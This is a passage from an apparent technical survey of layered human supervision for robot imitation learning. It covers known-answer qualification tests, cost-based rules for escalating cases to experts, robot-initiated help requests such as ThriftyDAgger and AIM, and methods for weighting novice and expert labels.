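All the success rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 attempts per policy. If there were 20 attempts, a 95% success rate has a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to nearly 100%. The improvement over the starting policy is too large and too consistent to be luck, but the exact final rates are uncertain.

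The last column depends on VLAC-CUT, a program that splits recordings of the robot working alone into segments. It estimates task progress throughout each recording on a scale where 0 is the starting state, 100 is a finished task and a negative number is worse than the start. It then labels each segment as progress, idling, a cause of failure or a recovery. Training uses only the progress and recovery segments. If a robot drops a test tube and picks it up again, training leaves out the drop and keeps the pick-up, so the next policy doesn't learn to drop the tube before picking it up.

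Zhai and colleagues tested this tool in seven matched comparisons. In each, two policies started from the same point and trained on the same number of human recoveries, but only one also trained on the cut recordings. In the second round of the microplate task, for example, both policies started at a 45% success rate. The one trained on recoveries alone gained 15 percentage points, and the one trained on both gained 45. Across the seven comparisons, adding the recordings made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large and the gain in throughput 1.2 to 3.4 times as large.

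These experiments do not isolate the effect of dividing roles, because the same two operators supervised the same twelve robots in both arms of every comparison. They also do not isolate the effect of cutting the recordings. One policy was trained on between 100 and 334 extra recordings and the other on none, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Training a policy on the same recordings uncut would have separated the two effects. The experiments also do not measure how often the takeover model requests a takeover too early, too late or not at all.

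Testing whether separate roles help would require a second team of two people who each watch, steer and reset six robots, with the same hours and tools. The specialised team may have an advantage because the teleoperator never has to stop to pick up a beaker and only one person needs the long training. But it could lose time when two robots need the teleoperator at once. Until someone runs this comparison, HELP is good evidence that two people with separate roles can run twelve robots, but it doesn't show whether separate roles are better than shared ones.

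### Qualification by known-answer cases

Before handing a task to a novice or a program, a manager can test them on cases with known answers. Even simple tests seem to help. When Sorokin and colleagues required workers to pass a multiple-choice test on the instructions, the share of good outlines rose from 77% to 100%, and the share of good groupings rose from 78% to 93%. These were small batches of 100 and 140 tasks, and the researchers thought 100% looked too high.

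They also proposed an early form of layered checking, in which workers would grade one another's submissions and a trusted supervisor would look only at those on which the grades disagreed. If two workers made the same mistake, their grades would agree and the supervisor would not see it. The researchers did not test the proposal, because in the experiment they checked every submission by hand.

Balsells and colleagues tested workers while they worked. In their simulated task, four of every twelve questions had known answers, and workers could get one wrong, answer "I don't know" to another, and still pass. This removed 12 of 78 workers. But with only four test questions, someone who picks between two answers at random gets at least three right 31% of the time.

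A more demanding procedure would have four steps:

1. Divide the work into types, by task and by kind of help, and keep apart the types in which a mistake can break something.
2. Have experts collect cases of each type from recordings. Some should be cases in which the right response is to leave the robot alone, and others cases in which it is to call an expert.
3. Present the cases in the interface the supervisor will use, and score each type separately.
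4. Let the supervisor handle only the types passed, and repeat the test when the robot, the task or the interface changes.

Some kinds of help, such as choosing waypoints, have no single right answer. Scoring for waypoints could follow Jiang and colleagues by running a simulation forward from the candidate's waypoint and counting the case as correct if the robot does better than it would have alone.

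Separate scores matter because an overall score can hide poor performance on failed attempts. Zhai and colleagues tested how well several programs judged whether 3,515 robot recordings ended in success. A version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, at 87%, against 84% for VLAC-CUT. But its F1 score for recordings that ended in failure or with the task unfinished, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, was 42 out of 100, compared with 61 for VLAC-CUT. VLAC-CUT would therefore be the better choice for deciding when a robot needs help, despite its lower overall accuracy.

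A supervisor whose true error rate is *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting *n* independent cases right in a row. For an error rate of 5% and 60 cases, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. Anyone who errs at least 5% of the time would pass less than one time in twenty, so 60 cases without an error put the error rate below about 5% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a test with no errors is 3 divided by the number of cases. Where a mistake could spill a dangerous liquid and the limit has to be 1%, the test needs about 300 cases.

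A test that allows no errors also rejects some good supervisors. A supervisor with a true error rate of 1% would fail the 60-case test 45% of the time. Allowing one error in 93 cases gives the same assurance, and this supervisor would then pass 76% of the time. When many candidates take the test, weaker ones can pass by luck. If twenty people who each err 5% of the time take the 60-case test, about one will pass. Retakes should therefore use new cases, and audits should continue after the supervisor starts work.

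These tests are quickest for the work that managers most want to hand over. The Mechanical Turk workers took about ten seconds per comparison, so 60 comparisons would take ten minutes. The robot took about 93 seconds per run of the test-tube task, so 60 runs would take an hour and a half, not counting the time to reset the racks. Programs can go through thousands of recordings at little cost, but the calculation holds only if the cases are independent and typical of the work. Sixty recordings of the same beaker in the same light may amount to little more than one case, because a program that gets the first right will probably get the rest right.

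## Deciding which cases go to an expert

Tests can show which types of case novices handle well, but cases within a type vary. A novice supervisor who has passed a test on picking up mugs, for example, will still encounter a mug wedged behind a glass jug. A system that escalates hard cases therefore also needs a way to decide, case by case, when to call the expert.

### The escalation rule

Escalation pays if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let *p*ₙ be the chance that the novice gets the case wrong, *p*ₑ the chance that the expert does, *C* the cost of an error and *c* the added cost of the expert's time. The expected cost is *p*ₙ*C* if the novice settles the case and *p*ₑ*C* + *c* if the expert does. The expert is therefore the cheaper choice when

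(*p*ₙ − *p*ₑ) × *C* > *c*

Suppose a case takes four minutes of an expert who costs $90 an hour, so *c* is $6, and the expert gets 2% of cases wrong. If the novice gets 6% wrong, calling the expert is worthwhile only when an error costs more than $150 (6 ÷ 0.04). If the novice gets 30% wrong, that threshold falls to about $21 (6 ÷ 0.28). It is never worth calling the expert to avoid dropping a plastic cup, which costs a dollar of somebody's time. If the error would mean wrecking a $400 instrument, the call is worthwhile once the novice's chance of error passes 3.5%.

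An average error rate can hide the cases worth escalating. If novices get 6% of cases wrong, an expert gets 2% wrong, and each error costs $100, sending every case to the expert prevents an average of $4 of loss per case but costs $6. However, the novices' 6% could combine a 2% error rate on the easy 90% of cases with a 42% error rate on the hard 10%. If the expert still gets only 2% of the hard cases wrong, escalating just those prevents an average of $40 of loss per case for the same $6.

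The rule counts only the current case, but an expert's answer may also teach the robot something. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general objective: minimise the cost of the trained model's errors plus the cost of all the labels. The simple rule comes closer to this if its left side also includes the future loss that the expert's label would prevent. That amount is hard to measure but probably largest early in training, so a new robot should escalate more than a mature one.

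### Five triggers and their blind spots

Nobody knows *p*ₙ for a particular case in advance. Each of the usual triggers for escalation is a substitute for it.

| Trigger | When it works well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of case types | People know the dangerous types in advance | Hard cases of a routine type |
| Robot's uncertainty or estimated risk | The robot has enough data to recognise trouble | Cases where the robot is confident and wrong |
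| Novice's request for help | Novices know their own limits | Mistakes the novice doesn't notice |
| Disagreement between novices | Novices make different mistakes | Mistakes that novices share |
| Learned prediction of difficulty | Experts have answered many similar cases | New kinds of difficulty |

A fixed list also wastes expert time. If every case involving glassware goes to the expert, that includes easy ones, such as an empty beaker standing upright in the middle of a table.

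Requests for help are easy to collect because an interface can let novices answer "I have no idea!" or decline a question, two responses that Herde and colleagues point out are open to a labeller. But in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, novices' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. So although a request is a good reason to call the expert, the lack of one is weak evidence that the novice is right.

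Sending cases to an expert when novices disagree requires two novices to judge every case. If each gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of the other, they will disagree on 18% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on only 1%. But if 5% of questions fool everyone, they will agree on a wrong answer at least 5% of the time. Combining several novices' answers into one label also fails to catch errors they all make.

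### When the robot asks for help

Most robotics research on this problem uses signals from the robot itself. SHIV, which Laskey's thesis describes in detail, reduces the number of labels that DAgger needs. After each round of training, it sorts the training situations into those where the policy reproduces the supervisor's action and those where it doesn't. It then uses a one-class support vector machine to find a region containing most of the situations in each group. A new situation counts as safe only if it lies inside the first region and outside the second, and the supervisor labels the rest.

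Two more familiar signals, a classifier's confidence and disagreement within a committee of classifiers, can fail because the robot keeps encountering new situations. Confidence usually rises with distance from the classifier's decision boundary, so a classifier can be very confident about a situation unlike anything in its training data. A committee trained on similar data can also agree on the wrong answer. On 50 simulated driving tracks, Laskey found that SHIV mistook fewer risky situations for safe ones than either signal did.

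SHIV matched DAgger's performance with 71% fewer labels in simulated driving and 64% fewer in a simulated grasping task with a human demonstrator. The saving depends on a setting for how far the safe region extends beyond the training data. In the driving task, a very cautious setting resulted in 5.8 crashes and 4,122 labels, a moderate one in 6.1 crashes and 1,524 labels, and a very permissive one in 13.2 crashes and 521 labels. SHIV only selects situations for labelling while the robot keeps driving through them, so it saves teaching time but doesn't prevent crashes.

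Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, wanted the robot to hand over control before it failed. They argued that unfamiliarity is not enough of a signal, because some familiar moments leave little room for error, such as threading a ring over a peg. Their method therefore uses two measures:

- Novelty. Several policies train on different random samples of the same demonstrations. The variance of their proposed actions, averaged over the components of the action, measures how unfamiliar the situation is.
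- Risk. A neural network estimates *Q*, the discounted chance that the robot will reach its goal from this situation with this action. The risk is 1 − *Q*.

The user chooses a target rate for calls to a person, such as 1% of time steps. The novelty and risk thresholds are then each set at the value that only 1% of the situations visited so far exceed. The robot calls a person if either measure passes its threshold, so the total can approach 2%. In the main simulation, novelty triggered calls on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The robot takes back control only when its action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median, which stops control from switching rapidly back and forth.

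In that simulation, which involved placing a ring over a peg, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to step in. Removing either the novelty or the risk measure lowered ThriftyDAgger's figure to 49. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than HG-DAgger (0.88 times per successful training run, against 1.49) but kept them longer (44 actions, against 20). It therefore suits a supervisor who loses a lot of time switching tasks better than one who is already watching and is paid by the minute.

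Ten people then supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, against 5.1 with the next best method, and the people matched 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which method is better.

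ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by how much a committee of models disagrees, an approach that performed poorly in Laskey's driving test. But Laskey's committee was three linear classifiers trained on heavily overlapping data, and neural networks may disagree more in unfamiliar situations. Hoque and colleagues did not compare ThriftyDAgger with SHIV, so their results don't show which measure of novelty is better.

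### Learning when a supervisor would step in

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) objected in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that a robot using ThriftyDAgger keeps asking about situations it has already mastered. Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) learns to score how likely a supervisor is to intervene. For each situation in the expert's recorded corrections, the expert's action gets a target score of −1, and the robot's current action gets +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set margin. As the robot improves, fewer of its actions get +1 and the scores fall.

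Another training term carries scores back from each situation to the one before it, so that the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. Without this term, success in simulated driving fell from 82% to 57%. The robot asks for help when its current score is in the top 5% of scores for the situations it has visited. The expert has to watch only the first two runs in full.

With about 2,000 steps of expert help, AIM's policy completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency, which is close to the relative gain in success (0.82 ÷ 0.58 = 1.41). The expert was in control for 24% of all training steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger, so the driving robot learned more from a similar amount of help. AIM needed less expert help in a simpler task,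 navigating four rooms in a grid world, where it reached 63% success with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

All the "experts" in these experiments were trained neural networks, which don't get tired or need time to understand a situation. ThriftyDAgger has been tested with real people and a physical robot, but AIM hasn't yet. Layered supervision also creates a particular problem for AIM, which learns from differences between the robot and whoever corrected it. If the robot picks up a bad habit from a novice's corrections, that difference disappears and nothing prompts the robot to ask for help.

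SHIV, ThriftyDAgger and AIM decide when to ask a human for help, but they can't choose which human to ask because they model only one supervisor. A robot that has never seen a cup on its side may be highly uncertain about something anyone could fix, yet confident about a crooked insertion that only an expert would notice. These methods are therefore best suited to calling the lowest level of supervisor. Deciding whether to send a case to a higher level requires evidence about the people as well as the robot.

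### Choosing a teacher by progress and cost

*The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (Nguyen, 2024) reviews methods in which a robot influences its own teaching and finds that only a few address when to ask and whom to ask. In one of these, from *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018), the robot judges teachers by how much it learns from them.

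The robot divides its possible goals into regions, such as short throws and long throws. For each region it has several options, which include practising alone and asking any of the teachers. Before and after each episode it measures how close it can get to the goal. The improvement, scaled by the number of movements it tried, is its progress. It then calculates

interest = average recent progress ÷ cost

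for each combination of region and option. In 70% of episodes it picks a combination with probability proportional to the amount by which its interest exceeds the lowest one. In another 25% it chooses in the same way but aims near its worst result in that region. In the remaining 5% it chooses at random, so that it can notice if a neglected teacher has become useful.

For example, suppose there is one region, and recent progress is 0.05 from practice, 0.10 from a novice and 0.30 from an expert. If practice and the novice each cost 1 and the expert costs 2, the interest values are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. After subtracting the lowest value from each, the robot asks the expert two-thirds of the time and the novice one-third. If the expert's cost rises to 6, the interest value for the expert drops to 0.05 and the robot asks only the novice, apart from the random episodes.

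Nguyen and Oudeyer tested the rule on a simulated arm that learned to throw a ball and to place it at chosen angles. One simulated teacher was good at throwing and two were good at placing, but the robot misread some of one placing teacher's movements. The robot could copy a teacher's movements, aim only for the same result, or practise alone. Across 8,000 movements, it made smaller errors than robots restricted to one way of learning, and it seldom copied the movements it misread. It learned which teachers and methods helped by tracking its own progress, without anyone grading the teachers.

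All three teachers had the same cost, however, so the robot never had to choose between a cheap weak teacher and an expensive strong one. The rule also rewards learning without accounting for safety. If the robot makes no progress on a goal, whoever helps it, it moves on to another goal. That is sensible during practice, but not when the robot is holding something dangerous, such as a flask of acid.

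### Paying for a better answer

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) includes prices and reliability directly. Its system learns how valuable different items are by asking teachers to compare them. It models their answers much as Balsells and colleagues modelled their crowd's, except that it multiplies the difference in value between two items by the teacher's reliability, β. If two items differ in value by 1, a teacher with β = 0 guesses, one with β = 1 picks the better item 73% of the time, and one with β = 50 is practically always right.

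At each step, the system can either act, without seeing how much value the action produced, or ask a particular teacher for a comparison, at a cost. It keeps a probability for each possible set of values, simulates sequences of future actions and questions, and takes the step with the highest expected total value after costs. It therefore asks an expert only when the answer is likely to improve enough later actions to justify its cost.

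In a simulation of recommending research papers, this approach did better than asking questions for a fixed period and then stopping. Choosing a specific teacher also did better than leaving the choice of teacher open. The framework has not been demonstrated on a robot, and its calculations are exact only because the set of possible values is small.

In this model, a less reliable teacher can be more informative than a more reliable one. A teacher with β = 50 picks the better item whether it is ahead by 1 or by 3, so the answers show the order but not the size of the gap. A teacher with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time when it is ahead by 1 and 95% when it is ahead by 3, so repeated questions show both. This depends on people making more mistakes when the options are close in value, and it would not hold for a novice who makes mistakes out of ignorance.

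*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that the system knows each teacher's chance of error in advance. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which deals with language models, also treats reliability as known, but it gives each teacher a separate reliability for each topic and chooses the question and the teacher together. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate reliability from past comparisons. For robots, known-answer tests could give a separate reliability estimate for each kind of help.

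### Predicting where novices and experts differ

A more direct approach is to predict when a novice's answer would differ from an expert's. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, analyse this mathematically, using the example of a medical resident, whose labels cost less but are sometimes wrong, and a physician, whose labels are treated as correct. Their algorithm trains a "difference classifier" on a sample of cases labelled by both. It then gets each new label from the physician if the classifier predicts a difference, and from the resident otherwise.

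An ordinary classifier is not good enough for this job. If it wrongly predicts agreement, the resident's mistake enters the training data as a correct label. Such mistakes tend to occur in the same kinds of case, so more data doesn't average them out. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore train the classifier to

- send as few cases as possible to the physician,
- while keeping the share of undetected differences below a fixed limit.

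In layered supervision, this means minimising the escalation rate while capping missed escalations (cases that the lower level gets wrong and doesn't pass up). The algorithm also trains the difference classifier only on cases that the main model cannot yet settle, so fewer cases need both labels.

The saving is not guaranteed, but it occurs if, for example, the resident agrees with the physician on some of the cases near the boundary between two answers. If the resident is wrong on nearly all of those, the physician has to label them anyway. The proof's sample sizes are also far too large to use directly. For a simple difference classifier with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 10, 95% confidence, and a target error equal to the share of cases still in doubt, the formula gives a sample size of about nine million cases with both labels. Bounds like this are usually very loose, so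 the useful result is the cap on missed escalations rather than the sample size.

The method also needs a difference classifier that can meet the cap. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) removes the requirement that the differences be perfectly learnable, which allows for labels with random errors and for neural networks. Chen tested this on images of handwritten digits with deliberately corrupted labels.

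### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a model trains to answer some cases itself and pass the others to a suitable person or program. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, train the answers and the choice of recipient together. (This literature calls every possible recipient an "expert", including weak ones.) For a case *x* with the right answer *y*, the loss is

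- 0 if the model answers correctly,
- 1 if it answers wrongly,
- *c*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) if it passes the case to recipient *j*.

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) gives the simplest choice of *c*ⱼ, which is 1 when recipient *j* is wrong and 0 otherwise. Adding a fee for the recipient's time produces the escalation rule, which sends each case to the recipient with the lowest expected loss. If an error costs $100, the expert's $6 fee adds 0.06 to the loss, so an expert who errs 2% of the time has an expected loss of 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. A novice who has no fee and errs 6% of the time has an expected loss of 0.06 and keeps the case. If the novice errs 30% of the time, the case goes to the expert.

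This loss jumps between values, so standard training methods cannot minimise it directly. Researchers replace it with a smooth substitute and prove that doing well on the substitute means doing well on the real loss. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gives one such proof, which assumes that at most one recipient has zero penalty in any case. This assumption fails if the penalty counts only errors, because a novice and an expert will both be right about many easy cases. Adding a penalty for the expert's time makes the assumption hold when there is one novice level with no such penalty.

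Mao and colleagues tested their method on two standard collections of small images. Applying it to robots is harder for two reasons. The training data must show how well each recipient would have done on each case, which for teleoperation means having several people rescue the robot from the same position. A poor rescue can also leave the robot in a worse place for whoever helps it next, a problem that doesn't arise when labeling separate images.

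### Sending difficult medical abstracts to experts

The clearest test of routing by difficulty comes from medical text. In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) worked with about 5,000 clinical trial abstracts in which crowd workers had marked the phrases describing treatments. They trained a model to predict which sentences the crowd would label badly. Medically trained experts then relabelled the 1,000 abstracts with the most difficult sentences and, for comparison, 1,000 abstracts chosen at random. Relabelling both sets cost $3,000 in total.

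| Training labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Crowd labels only | 65.25 |
| Experts on 1,000 random abstracts, crowd on the rest | 68.34 |
| Experts on the 1,000 most difficult abstracts, crowd on the rest | 70.33 |
| Experts on both sets, crowd on the rest | 70.60 |

With the same amount of expert work, relabelling difficult abstracts raised the score by 5.1 points, compared with 3.1 for random ones. Relabelling only the 600 hardest brought the score to 68.1, nearly as high as relabelling 1,000 random ones did. Adding the random set to the difficult set raised the score by almost nothing. This pattern is what the escalation rule predicts, though the scores are for one kind of phrase and a two-point difference between trained models could be partly chance.

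Disagreement within the crowd would have been a poor substitute for the difficulty model, because its correlation with difficulty was only about 0.3. Workers mostly erred by overlooking phrases, and in many sentences they all missed a phrase that a trained model had marked. In some of these sentences the model was wrong, but others were hard sentences on which the workers agreed and were wrong.

Yang and colleagues needed a reference answer to define difficulty. They used experts' labels for 191 test abstracts and a model's predictions for the training set. A robotics team could begin the same way, by having experts review a few hundred novice interventions and training a model to predict the bad ones. Whether this would work as well is unknown, because a grasp may be difficult due to friction or weight that the camera doesn't show, whereas a sentence's difficulty is visible in the text.

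### When the probabilities are wrong

Underestimating *p*ₙ can lose much more money than overestimating it. Suppose an error costs $100 and the same $6 expert is available. If a novice's true error rate is 30% but the estimate is 6%, the novice keeps a case that should have gone to the expert, at an expected loss of $22. If the true rate is 6% but the estimate is 30%, the expert takes the case needlessly, at an expected loss of $2. As long as the expert is at least as accurate as the novice, an unnecessary call to the expert wastes at most $6, whereas failing to make a necessary one can lose nearly the full cost of the error.

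Sending every doubtful case to an expert can cost more than sending none. If 95 cases in 100 are easy and 5 are hard, with the error rates above, escalating everything wastes $190 on the easy cases, while escalating nothing loses $110 on the hard ones. Escalating when in doubt makes most sense for the types of case in which an error is very expensive.

The expert's error rate needs an estimate too, because cases that are hard for novices are often hard for experts. If the novice errs on 30% of hard cases and the expert on 25%, an error has to cost more than $120, rather than $21, to justify consulting the expert. A model that predicts only difficulty would send the expert many cases on which the expert is little more accurate than the novice.

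A robot's signals need conversion before they can go into the rule. ThriftyDAgger's risk, for example, isn't a probability of failure, because *Q* shrinks with distance from the goal. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a *Q* of about 0.37 and a risk of 0.63. Hoque and colleagues need the measure only to rank situations, which it can do well. But a threshold based on ranking calls a person for the worst 1% of situations whether or not they are worth $6. A manager with a fixed number of expert hours may want that, provided the ranking reflects the benefit per expert minute.

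One remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold as results come in. In *ASKDAGGER*, by Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), an uncertain robot shows the teacher its planned action, and the teacher accepts it or supplies a better one. The method compares these responses with the robot's uncertainty and adjusts the threshold to maintain a chosen target, such as sensitivity, the share of the robot's bad plans that trigger a question. The robot also occasionally asks at random, because otherwise it would get no feedback on plans with low uncertainty.

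The same procedure could set the threshold between novices and experts if novices record their own answer before passing a case up. Comparing the two answers then shows whether the case needed an expert. Without the novice's answer, the expert's answer shows how to handle that case but doesn't help improve decisions about which cases to escalate.

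## Training on labels of unequal quality

Labels from novices and experts usually end up in one dataset, and the robot learns a single policy from all of them. If every label counts equally, the many labels from novices outweigh the few from experts, but discarding the novices' labels would waste most of the training data. How to use both depends on why two labels for the same case differ, since one may be wrong or both may be right.

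### Voting and shared mistakes

The simplest way to combine several answers to the same question is a majority vote. Suppose three novices judge whether a mug is in the gripper, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to 89.6%. Five novices reach 94.2%.

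Now suppose one case in ten misleads every novice, perhaps because the camera angle makes a mug leaning on the gripper look held. If each novice is still right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on 88.9% of the other cases. A majority of three is then right on 96.6% of those cases and none of the misleading ones, which makes it right on 86.9% of all cases. Five novices reach 89.0%, and accuracy cannot exceed 90% however many novices vote. The two extra votes cost the same as before but add only about two percentage points instead of nearly five.

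### Weighting votes by skill

A plain vote also ignores differences in skill. If errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives a supervisor who is right with probability *p* a weight of

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and picks the answer with the larger total. This quantity is called the log-odds. A novice at 80% gets a weight of 1.39 and an expert at 95% gets 2.94. The expert therefore outweighs two novices who agree (2.77) but not three (4.16). The win over two novices is narrow, since the expert is right in only 54% of such disagreements. When three novices agree against the expert, they are right 77% of the time.

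Shared mistakes reverse that last result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases mislead every novice, and an expert is right on 95% of both the misleading cases and the rest. The expert is then right on 95 of the misleading cases, while all three novices are wrong. On the other 900, the three novices are right and the expert wrong about 32 times, and the opposite happens about once. The expert is therefore right in 96 of the 128 cases where the expert disagrees with all three novices, or 75%, but the log-odds rule selects the novices' label every time because it treats their shared mistake as three separate pieces of evidence. To correct for this, a manager has to know how often novices are wrong together, as well as how often each is wrong.

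### Estimating skill from the labels themselves

Weighting labels by reliability requires each supervisor's error rates, but most cases have no known answer to check against. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate these rates from the labels alone. Their method estimates a confusion matrix for each supervisor, which is a table of how often they give each answer for each true answer. For example, a novice might recognise 95% of secure grasps but also call 40% of slipping ones secure. This novice's "slipping" labels are stronger evidence than their "secure" labels, which a single accuracy figure would not show. "Slipping" multiplies the odds of a slip by 12 (0.60 ÷ 0.05), while "secure" multiplies the odds of a secure grasp by about 2.4 (0.95 ÷ 0.40).

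The method alternates between two calculations, a procedure called expectation maximisation. It can start from the majority vote as a provisional answer to each case and fill in everyone's confusion matrix by comparison. It then uses the matrices to recalculate how probable each answer is:

probability of answer *c* ∝ (how common *c* is) × (each supervisor's chance of giving their label if *c* is true)

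The new probabilities produce better matrices, and the cycle repeats until the numbers settle.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds*, point out that this approach gives each person the same error rates on every case. They expect features that confuse one labeller to confuse similar labellers too. If most novices share a mistake, the provisional answers will contain it, and an expert who disagrees will look unreliable. Li and colleagues describe one model, CoNAL, that separates a shared pattern of errors from each person's own. A more direct remedy is to include a small set of cases with trusted answers. Younesian, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Learning from Noisy Crowd to Supervised Machine Learning Models*, use such a set to estimate each labeller's confusion matrix. They train a network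 on that person's labels and record its predictions for trusted cases of each type.

### Skill that varies from case to case

Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario*, let each person's reliability depend on the case. Their model treats a label from supervisor *t* as the true answer plus random noise with variance

σₜ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*ₜ·*x* − γₜ))

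Here *x* is a list of numbers describing the case, and the model learns *w*ₜ and γₜ for each supervisor. The method again alternates between estimating the true answers and updating *w*ₜ and γₜ. It also learns from unlabelled cases by assuming that similar cases tend to have the same answer.

Yan and colleagues tested their method by dividing each of seven public datasets into five clusters and simulating five labellers. Each labeller was perfect on one cluster and wrong 35% of the time on the others. If the clusters are equal in size, each labeller is right 72% of the time overall, so a rule that gives each person a single weight reduces to a majority vote, which is right about 87% of the time. Taking each label from the expert on that cluster would get every label right. Their method was the most accurate in almost every comparison, although the simulation had exactly the kind of variation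 in expertise that the method is designed to detect.

Another test used five cardiologists' grades of heart-wall movement in 220 ultrasound sequences. The method did best when few cases had labels. When every case was labelled, it did about as well as a version that assumed each doctor had one fixed level of skill. The "true" answers were the doctors' majority votes, so a model got no credit for finding mistakes that most of them shared.

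### Estimating a demonstrator's expertise

Robot demonstrations are harder to compare than answers to a fixed set of questions, because two people rarely face exactly the same situation. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) handles this with ILEED, a method that learns the policy and each demonstrator's expertise together. ILEED requires a record of who gave each demonstration, but not a rating of that person's skill.

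For each situation *s* and demonstrator *i*, the model computes an expertise ρ between 0 and 1 by comparing the skills the situation requires with the skills the person has. When there is a fixed set of possible actions, it assumes that the person chooses action *a* with probability

ρ × π(*a*|*s*) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

where π is the ideal policy. With four actions, an expertise of 0.6 and an ideal policy that always goes left, the person goes left 70% of the time. For continuous movements, lower expertise means a wider spread around the ideal action. Training adjusts the policy and the expertise values to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. An action from someone with low expertise then has little influence on the policy, because the model explains most of it as noise.

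Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on robomimic's nut-placing task, Square, using demonstrations from its six human operators. Across seven combinations of operators, ILEED's success rate averaged 66.4%, compared with 61.6% for a strong version of behaviour cloning. But when trained on all six operators' demonstrations, both methods scored 78.0%. This full mixture most resembles a layered team's dataset, so the results offer modest support for estimating expertise in such a dataset.

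These robot experiments gave each operator one expertise value for all situations, because letting it vary didn't help. Variation mattered only in a simulation with three demonstrators, each skilled in one of three grid worlds. When they acted almost entirely at random outside their own grid world, ILEED's policy scored 0.70, against 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When all three were skilled everywhere, the policy scored slightly lower than they did (0.89 against 0.94).

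ILEED treats poor skill as random noise. This fits a novice whose hand shakes, but not one who always grips a cup by the rim. If most demonstrators share the same bad habit, the most likely explanation of the data under this model is that the habit is correct. Detecting the error still requires labels from experts outside the group.

### Different labels that are both right

Two skilled people can steer a robot around opposite sides of an obstacle. If a policy must output a single action and is trained on squared error, it minimizes that error by outputting the average of their labels. When half the labels are +1 (up) and half are −1 (down), the average is 0 and the robot drives at the obstacle. Giving one person's labels less weight doesn't solve this unless it removes that person's route altogether.

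*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the problem in a simulated maze. A program gave 100 demonstrations, going above or below an obstacle at random. Testing added a crosswind further along the maze to push the robot off course. In 100 trials, ordinary behaviour cloning never got past the point where the two routes split.

Their alternative is an energy-based policy. A neural network gives each action *a* in situation *s* an energy *E*(*s*, *a*), which is low when the action resembles what supervisors did there. The probability of an action is

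π(*a*|*s*) = e^(−*E*(*s*, *a*)) / *Z*(*s*)

where *Z*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Up and down can both have low energy while straight ahead has high energy, so the robot picks one of the two routes instead of their average. On its own this policy got past the fork but failed in the wind. After interactive training, in which supervisors also showed it how to recover, it succeeded in all 100 trials.

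Several valid routes also confuse the usual measure of uncertainty. If one model in a committee goes up and another goes down, their actions differ widely even though both are right, so the robot calls for help it doesn't need. IIFL instead trains two energy models on different random samples of the data and compares their whole distributions of actions, using the Jeffreys divergence:

*D* = average of (*E*₂ − *E*₁) over actions drawn from π₁ + average of (*E*₁ − *E*₂) over actions drawn from π₂

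Each term measures how much worse one model rates the actions that the other rates highly. If both models rate up and down equally, *D* is near zero. If they have learned different things because the situation is unfamiliar, *D* is large. The *Z* terms, which are very hard to compute, cancel out.

Datta and colleagues tested IIFL with 100 simulated robots and ten programs acting as supervisors. In a cube-stacking task, the supervisors formed four groups, each gripping a different face of the cube. IIFL completed 26.7 tasks on average, compared with 7.0 for a version with ordinary policies. The robots' policy did not change during this test, so the test measured how well they used their initial training and the help they received, not how well they learned from that help.

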